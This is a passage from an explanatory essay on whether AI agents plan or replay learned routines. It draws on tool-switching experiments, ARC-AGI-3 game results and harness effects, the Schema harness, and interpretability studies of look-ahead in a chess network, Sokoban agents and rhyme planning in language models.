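The agents may also have had little to gain from switching tools. In one session, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept calling failed tools from group A, then took a 1:30 p.m. slot from a supporting tool and drafted the email. In another session with the same request, it found a working tool in group C, which returned the same slot. Ye's scoring counts the turn in the first session as a failure, but a planner that already had a usable time would have had little reason to search for another tool.

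Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The score for this experiment is the chance that calls drawn at random, one from each period after a change, would all go to the working group. With these instructions, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5's hardly changed and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose only slightly. So the two stronger models could switch but often did not by default. The prompt supplied the switching strategy, so this result does not show that they could have worked one out themselves. In a few extra sessions, error messages saying that a tool was temporarily unavailable made almost no difference to either of these two models.

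### Agents placed off course

A learned sequence can also fail when the agent reaches a state that isn't in the sequence. Bang, Park and colleagues (*Lost in Recovery*, 2026) tested this with five agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took a successful run by each agent, returned the computer to a point partway through, and had a copy of the agent make a deliberate mistake, usually a single action. The agent then took over.

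To score it, the researchers checked whether the agent had undone the mistake. The screen had to match the earlier one almost exactly, and the remaining actions of the original run had to complete the task when the researchers carried them out. Without any instruction to undo the mistake, the agents rarely did so:

| Agent | Recovered, up to 2 steps allowed | Recovered, up to 10 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
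| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Asking the agents to return to the earlier state raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average. The gains were largest for the general-purpose models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and Qwen. EvoCUA-32B, which its developers had trained extensively on computer tasks, almost never recovered on the Linux tasks even when asked. Bang and colleagues suggest that training on runs that only move forward may weaken a model's ability to go back. If so, this is one way training could produce replay. But the models differ in many other ways, so we can't confirm this from the comparison.

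The low rates without instructions are weaker evidence of replay than they look, because the measure counts only a return to the earlier state. Someone who opens the wrong menu will often go straight to the right one and finish the job. An agent that did this would be planning well, but the measure would count it as a failure. This may also be why three of the agents scored lower with more steps, since they had more time to move on with the task. A better test of planning would compare how often agents finish the task from the wrong state, by any route, with how often they finish it from the right one.

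Some individual errors look more like replay. In another experiment, agents that had gone wrong tried to restore an earlier state and then continued the task. One agent scrolled down to find a font in a menu, although a terminal window now covered the screen. Another clicked the button to align some text without first selecting the text. Both actions would have made sense in the state the agent was trying to restore. But the harness had removed the later steps from each agent's history and added a message that the environment had been recovered. The agents may therefore have been planning, but mistakenly relied on that message instead of the screen.

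## Tests in games the agent has never seen

When researchers change a familiar task, most of it stays the same, so an agent may still be able to replay much of what it learned. Giving the agent a new game without telling it the rules or the goal leaves it less to replay. It then has to find out what its actions do before it can plan with them.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 such games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The best models scored under 1% when it came out in March 2026 and 100% by November, so it provides evidence about both failing and successful agents.

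### How the games work

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) shows the agent a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The agent has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. It has to work out what these do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play occasionally wins it, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

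In the game ls20, for example, the player carries a symbol to a goal. The player must first make the symbol match a target by touching markers that rotate or recolor it, and must reach the goal before running out of energy (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, *Schema*, 2026).

Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed at first sight. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the total number of participants at 458. Their results set the baseline for scoring. If an agent takes a actions on a level, and h is roughly the median for people who completed it, then

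level score = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first of six levels and then gets stuck scores 1/21 for the game, or about 5%. The baseline leaves out people who gave up, so 100% is a higher standard than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

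Only actions in the game count against the agent, not the thinking between them. An agent that can predict the effects of its actions therefore has an advantage over one that tries everything in the game itself.

### What hidden games rule out

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models, which involves some risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. The other 55 are for its competition.

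The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by repeating recorded human play, to show how little a score on those games proves. This is pure replay and would be useless in a hidden game. A lookup table of solutions would be useless there too, since someone would have had to solve the hidden games to fill it.

An agent might still use general routines it learned elsewhere, such as pressing each key once to see what moves, or trying standard goals like reaching a marked square or making one pattern match another. The designers tried to limit this by avoiding similarities with existing video games. They also treated two of their games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules.

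A developer could also train a model on a huge number of imitation games. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles on colored grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's color code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model had clearly learned the format, but this is not evidence that it had learned the hidden answers. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the strongest models, so they cannot rule out similar training for ARC-AGI-3.

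An agent with a routine for exploring is still planning if it uses what it learns about the keys to choose its actions. An agent with a routine for playing a particular kind of game is closer to replaying a plan, because the routine also supplies its actions.

### How the early models failed

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the hidden games, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, although it had come close to the best classical planner on renamed planning tasks. Those tasks came with complete rules, so a model can plan well with rules it has read and still be unable to use that skill when it has to discover the rules.

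GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked for the causes of these low scores in 160 recorded runs, though the runs were on the public games. Staff wrote a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but did not build a rule from it. In a game about a paint container, Opus had found by step 4 that one key turned the container and by step 6 that another poured the paint, but it never combined these findings to reproduce the target pattern.

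The failure closest to replay was mistaking a new game for a known one. The models interpreted the games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and many others, then used their actions to test ideas from those games. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, an arcade game where a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, because the two looked similar on screen. It chose its actions on that basis and scored 0%.

Even so, this may have been planning with the wrong transition model. If an agent believes it controls a paddle, moving the paddle towards a ball is sensible. We could tell planning from replay once the game contradicts this belief, because a planner should revise it, while an agent replaying a routine would carry on. GPT-5.5 often did neither. In a game about mirrored movement, for example, it correctly described the mirror effect but kept wondering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower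 of Hanoi.

Opus 4.7 tended to commit to one theory, sometimes a wrong one that happened to work. In the game ka59, it won the first level in 37 actions while acting on the mistaken theory that a click teleported the active character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but Opus kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. Someone who saw only the first level would have thought Opus understood the game, which is one reason the scoring gives later levels more weight.

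GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the official runs, so ARC Prize studied a separate run in which it prompted the model to describe its thinking. Such a prompt can change how a model plays.

### The effect of memory

Some of these failures may have come from the harness. OpenAI found in July 2026 that the official harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

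OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. When an agent forgets its plan, testers can wrongly conclude that it never had one.

ARC Prize defended its choice on grounds of fairness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, saying that one standard set-up without settings from particular companies makes models comparable. Since September, it has reported results from two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" keeps the model's reasoning state between moves and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the 55 semi-private games:

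| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra may have been thinking in text by writing its thoughts in its replies. That might also explain why "none" beat "low" on the standard harness, which keeps a model's notes but not its hidden reasoning.

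Constantin also warns against the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% from July, because the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain.

By December, several models were close to the maximum. The table combines ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-harness scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*:

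| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The models' ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard one, where the model itself has to select what to keep in memory. Smaller models remain far behind. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, at 2.55%, although Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC Prize's first puzzle benchmark. Developers who build agents on cheaper models cannot assume that those models share the abilities of the leading ones.

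### How GPT-6 Astra played

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it learned to win.

These counts are stronger evidence of planning than the wins alone. Trial and error in the game would have taken many actions, and a stored solution is unlikely because the games were hidden. A template from another game could happen to save actions on some levels, but to explain these counts, it would have to do so on almost all of them, including late levels that combine several rules.

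Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It wrote them in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what the controls did and what it still planned to do. In one game with colored mechanisms that change length, a plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colors of two mechanisms, and the other numbers are target lengths. Another note listed the coordinates of the button for each operation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already begun to translate games into algebra in July and had formulated equations for reflections.

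Notes like these contain what planning requires, including a state, some knowledge of what actions do, and a sequence of actions that leads to some result. A written rationale may not match the computation behind an action, but on the standard harness, Astra uses the notes to carry its conclusions from one move to the next. Researchers could check how much Astra relies on the notes by changing one recorded length and seeing whether its next moves change to fit.

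ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat when it met the guards, and then added another that modeled moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. These programs recorded Astra's beliefs about the game in a form that other people can read and test.

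### Schema: writing the rules as a program

Zeng and colleagues built a harness called Schema around this idea. The language model writes a program P that predicts the next screen:

(ô′, z′) = P(z, o, a)

Here o is the current screen, a is an action, z is the program's memory, ô′ is the predicted next screen and z′ is the updated memory. The language model has to write the transition model P itself and may get it wrong.

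Play then goes through a cycle:

1. The language model writes or revises P.
2. The harness runs P on every past move and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The language model sets a target, which may be winning, reaching some halfway point or testing an uncertain rule. It also picks a search method, such as A\*, and the harness uses it to look for a sequence of actions inside P. This costs no actions in the game.
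4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If a prediction fails, it cancels the rest of the plan and returns the surprising result to the language model.

In ls20, for example, P might predict that the symbol stays orange when it touches a certain marker. If the symbol turns blue, the harness stops, and the language model adds the marker's effect to the program.

With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. The same model scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary harness for programming work. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 45.4% to 86.1%. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions:

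| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checks against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without the search tool | 59.2% |
| With a description in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without checks during play | 52.4% |

Ten games are too few to rank the reduced versions, but the complete one beat each of them by more than ten points.

Two of the runs show that an agent can know a game's rules, at least as far as it has seen them, and still plan badly with them. A total score doesn't separate these two abilities. On level 5 of ls20, the version without the search tool had a program that correctly predicted all 252 recorded moves. Opus then worked out its routes by hand and took 233 actions, while the complete version took 65.

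On level 2, the version without checks during play assumed it could use refueling stations more than once. It carried on for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had already failed. Even a plan an agent worked out itself can turn into something like replay if nothing checks it against the results.

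Results on the public games are weak evidence about new ones, as the foundation's replay program demonstrates. A harness can also suit some games and not others. In the foundation's early tests, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema elsewhere, including in MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms. There, GPT-6 Astra learned in one room that the player slides on ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it applied that rule in a new ice maze, found a 38-action route and completed it without a wrong prediction. The layout was new, so a remembered route would not have helped.

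### Whether the model or the harness plans

These set-ups divide the work differently:

| Set-up | What lasts from move to move | What predicts the effects of actions | What finds the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | Notes the model keeps | The model | The model |
| Provider adapter | The model's reasoning state, condensed when long | The model | The model |
| PRO-LONG | A record of the game, notes and code | The model and programs it writes | The model and programs it writes |
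| Schema | A record of the game and the program P | P, which the model writes | Usually a search routine that the harness runs |

The provider adapter has no simulator or search routine. It only preserves what the model has already worked out, so Astra does the planning itself when it scores 99.9% with the adapter. The title of Constantin's article is therefore only partly right. The harness accounts for the gap between Astra's two scores, but memory alone does not produce the higher score, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games with a similar harness.

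In Schema, the language model and the harness plan together. The search routine would work with any correct program, but it cannot discover a rule or choose a goal. The language model does both, then often leaves the search to the routine. Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo also pairs a language model with ordinary software, but its rules come from outside the language model. In Schema, if a rule changed mid-game, a prediction would fail, the plan would stop and the language model would have to repair the program. The combined system is therefore planning, even if the language model alone would plan less well.

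Models seem to need this help less when they are stronger or think longer. Zeng and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Astra on 21 public text games with hidden rules from the DiG-bench benchmark. At medium effort, it won 11 games in a basic harness and 19 in Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 in Schema.

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared agents required to maintain a program of the rules with agents required only to describe the rules in text. With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the simplest program version at both effort settings. The version that also simplified its program and checked it against past moves always came first, but it used far more resources. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, even the text version completed every public level, in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.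 That agent could still write and run Python, so this was not planning by the language model alone. Sol was released after the public games, and Rodionov did not test it on hidden ones.

For anyone relying on an agent, the combination of model and harness matters more than the model alone. A company that runs GPT-6 Astra in a harness that discards the model's reasoning may get the agent that scored 62.7%.

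### What the games leave out

Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist and prominent critic of AI hype, wrote that Astra looked "pretty impressive". He has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, and he felt vindicated to see OpenAI's model build them. He still wanted to see more, according to gleem in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. Near-perfect scores don't show how robust the ability is outside games of this kind.

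ARC Prize does not treat the scores as proof of general intelligence either. It notes that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals, and lack the complexity of the real world. Determinism makes it much easier to learn from a mistake, because a failed prediction means the agent has misunderstood a rule or overlooked part of the state. On a live website, a prediction might also fail because of a slow server or another user, so an agent that rewrote its rules after every failure would soon have bad rules.

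The levels are also designed to build on earlier rules. A key that an agent learns to use in level 1 normally does the same thing in level 6, so the games give little evidence about whether the agent would abandon a rule that stopped working. The older agents in Ye's scheduling test often went back to a tool after it had stopped working. A hidden game in which a familiar key changed its function at level 5 would test whether the newer models have the same weakness.

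## Evidence from inside the network

Almost all the tests so far judge an agent by what it does, so even a long run of good choices leaves some doubt about whether it looked ahead or followed a habit. Researchers with access to a network's internals can look for the plan itself and check whether the network uses it.

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations, several thousand per token in a large language model. A probe, like those Arghal and colleagues trained on their grid-world agent, shows what information the activations contain, but the network may not use that information. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, though counting in twos takes no planning.

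Researchers find out what a network uses by changing its activations and watching whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a pattern of numbers that pushes the network towards or away from a concept. In ablation, they set activations to zero.

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a longer list of features. Most features are zero on any given input, and ideally each responds to a single concept, such as accountants. Researchers can then strengthen or weaken one concept.

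### Look-ahead in a chess network

Games are a good place to start because their rules are known exactly and many positions have one best line of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network from Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines. The full engine combines this network with a search program, but the study uses the network alone. The network reads one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Without search, it is still rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

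The researchers needed positions that simple rules of thumb would not solve, so from 900,000 puzzles they kept the about 22,500 that the full network solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a sacrifice that makes sense only because Black has to take the knight with a pawn and White can then checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

Leela keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could patch one square at a time. For each puzzle, they found a small change, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the run on the altered position into the run on the original one. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives to the right move.

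In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network.

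Another experiment makes it less likely that Leela represented the rook move only because it often follows such a knight move. Some of the network's components pass information between squares along the lines on which a particular piece can move. Jenner and colleagues blocked this information from leaving the third move's square, so that the network could represent the rook on h4 but not what the rook would attack from there. In 60% of the puzzles used for this test, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Leela's choice therefore often depended on what the later move would achieve.

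They did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that it considers several lines and looks ahead to about the seventh move, counting both players' moves.

Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not act on it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed each layer's activations into the part of Leela that picks the move, to see what the network would have played at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, this gave the winning move at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The experiments that had revealed look-ahead in solved puzzles gave similar results here, so the look-ahead was still working.

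In 87.3% of these puzzles, the winning line required a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quieter move. Its later layers increasingly favored safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network against this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same steering but failed 129 that it had solved without it.

Leela's preference for safety works like a habit. It helps Leela in ordinary games but persists in positions where the network has found a better move. In 97% of the puzzles Leela failed, its estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. Someone who saw only the moves would conclude that Leela had not looked ahead.

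### Plans in Sokoban agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and error. Its designers had not given it a model of the rules or a search routine.

The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Other probes predicted the agent's own route. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the arrows became more accurate.

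They then edited these plans in levels that had a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. On the squares of the short route, they added the pattern that the probes had associated with "never", and on one square they added the pattern for the direction that starts the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| What the edit changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random edits, all layers |
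|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

The edits marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to supply the rest.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network builds its routes. Part of its memory consists of what they call path channels, which are grids that match the board. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means a box there will go right. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

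The connections between path channels encode how each move changes a position, so they contain part of a transition model. They extend a route square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps so that another route can form. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

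This is the clearest internal evidence of planning in a network not designed to plan. The agent represents what its moves do and uses this to build routes. Bush and colleagues also give examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appear or disappear during a level. But these are small networks trained on a single game, and a language model could work quite differently.

### A rhyme chosen before its line

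A language model writes one token at a time, so it could in principle write most of a line of verse without knowing how the line will end. The best-known evidence that some models choose the ending first comes from a 2025 study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at the company. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

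*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes how features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When those features were suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When a feature for "green" was added, the line ended in "green", which does not rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed, since "like a starving" suits "rabbit" but not "habit".

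Only Anthropic can repeat this experiment, because outsiders have no access to the model's activations. According to *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), the injected word appeared in the new line in 70% of 25 poems, and Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. So even this model did not always show signs of choosing the rhyme in advance.

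### Planning forward and backward

Hanna and Ameisen give a strict definition of latent planning with two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" illustrates the difference between forward and backward planning. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later, which would be forward planning. There would be no backward planning, because the model would write "is" in between whatever the capital was called.

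The natural ending for "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". A model that has not yet selected "accountant" has no good basis for writing "an" instead of the more common "a". Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like this to five open models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion did better, but only the one with 14 billion wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

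The larger models had active features for "accountant" before they wrote the article. When the researchers set these features to zero, the models became less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When they multiplied the features by five in cases a model had got wrong, it became much more likely to write "an". Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The models write "a" by default, which usually works, and the planned word matters mainly when they need to write "an" instead.

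One simpler explanation is that the feature for "accountant" raises the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. The researchers tested this by changing the feature while holding all the others fixed. The effect on "an" was much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including some that represent the choice of article. Another explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where similar features affected the choice between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters often worked out the number correctly and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

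In couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to write most of the second line without preparing the rhyme, though it rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the line, features for an approaching line ending led it to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the sound features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Short phrases were the exception. For example, a feature for "night" sometimes became active just before the model wrote "in the night".

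### How common latent planning is

Maar and colleagues reached a more generous conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and describe implicit planning, their term for latent planning, as universal among them. To steer a model from "-ing" rhymes to "-ight" rhymes, they collected first lines of both kinds and calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activations for "-ight" lines − average activations for "-ing" lines).

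The researchers added the steering vector v at one position, usually the last word of the first line. Given a line about freedom and "a bird's wing", Google's Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme with steering about as often as they produced the correct one without it.

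To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word of a couplet's second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. Every model filled it with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering toward a different rhyme sound, the models filled the gap with that sound about as often. Steering also changed whether the models used "a" or "an" in answers to questions.

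Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. They then patched in activations from a prompt whose first line ended in a different sound, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line took the new rhyme:

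| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

All the models carried rhyme information at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. Around layer 30, five small components in that model copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Each figure comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between 67% in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in every other model is too large for the small sample to explain.

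*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test. A feature counts as planning only if it points to a later word and suppressing it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word. If the feature matters only immediately before the later word, the model is improvising. Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes, but the features for "habit" had no effect until just before that word. Jacopin likewise found that changing rhyme features at the line break had no effect in Gemma-2-2B or Llama 3.2 1B, whereas changing them just before the rhyming word worked.

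The same small model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of the 60 programming tasks it solved as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the rest. The version of the model without instruction training solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. One of its failures occurred because it was planning toward two different formulas at once. When the researchers suppressed a feature for the minus sign in the wrong formula, it wrote the right one. A model can therefore fail because it planned for the wrong output.

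### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Where the main change was made | What had to follow | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | End of the first line | New rhyme, with better preparation for it | None clearly |
| Maar and colleagues | Usually the last word of the first line | New rhyme, with words that lead to it | All 23 |
| Ma and Rui | Line break | New rhyme | Gemma-3-27B |
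| Nainani and colleagues, couplet | Any earlier position | Changes to the next word, a word in between and the rhyme | Not Gemma-2-2B, the only one tested |

Both studies show that most models draw the rhyme from the last word of the first line, and they differ more over whether to call this planning than over what they measured. Maar and colleagues also tried steering at the line break, which had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2, and they found that patching at the last word worked in most models.

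A model has to represent the word "fright" after reading it, whether or not it plans. Changing that representation would change the rhyme even if the model only looked back for a sound to match at the end of the second line. The line break has no sound of its own, so rhyme information that a model keeps and uses there is better evidence of preparation. But a model could also prepare for the rhyme throughout the second line by repeatedly looking back at the last word of the first. Ma and Rui's negative results therefore show that most models do not use the line break to prepare the rhyme, but the results do not rule out planning.

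The results do conflict on whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it. Maar and colleagues found such preparation in every model they tested, including those in the Qwen3 family, while Hanna and Ameisen found little in Qwen3 couplets, perhaps partly because they left the first line in view during their test. That line continued to supply a rhyme, which could hide a modest contribution from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, but a model could pass their test by choosing the rhyme only two or three words ahead. If it chooses "night" and then writes "in the", those two words will often be enough to make it produce "night" again. The steering patterns Maar and colleagues used may also carry some meaning as well as sound, since lines that end in "pain" and "rain" tend to be about certain subjects.

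Most plausibly, even small models prepare for a word shortly before they write it, and larger models do so more often. There is much less evidence that models choose a word a whole line ahead and shape the line around it. The best example is Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma-3-27B sets up the rhyme before the second line begins, but Ma and Rui did not test whether the rhyme shapes the rest of the line.

### A plan template can also be present in advance

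The second line of a couplet is only about eight tokens long, while a coding agent may take hundreds of actions, some of which depend on results it cannot foresee. A model that can store one word internally for the length of a line may be unable to plan such a task internally. It may not need to, because a reasoning model can write its plan down.

Latent planning is also compatible with replay. In one of the tasks that Nainani and colleagues classified as planning, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python numbers elements from 0, so the usual code ends with "key=lambda x: x[1]". While the model was predicting the comma before this phrase, a feature for the "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket and left the phrase out.

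This meets their strict definition, but Python programmers write that phrase constantly, and a model that had learned it as a fixed sequence could also represent its end while writing its beginning. Similarly, an agent following "find the bug, reproduce it, patch it, test it" might represent the test from the start without having worked out what the test would do.

Changing the rules could help tell these cases apart. Researchers could describe a version of Python that numbers elements from 1, so that the second element is x[2], and check which number the feature points to when the model writes the comma. If it still points to 1, the model is probably replaying the phrase. If it points to 2, the model has at least adjusted its plan to the new rule. This doubt applies less to the Sokoban agents, because they build their routes one move at a time from a representation of what each move does.

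### Plans inside agents

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked inside two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B as they moved through a 5 × 5 grid. The agent sees only the squares next to it and remembers those it has already seen. The agents often moved back and forth between the same squares. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 81.2% of its runs and reached the goal in only 12.6%.

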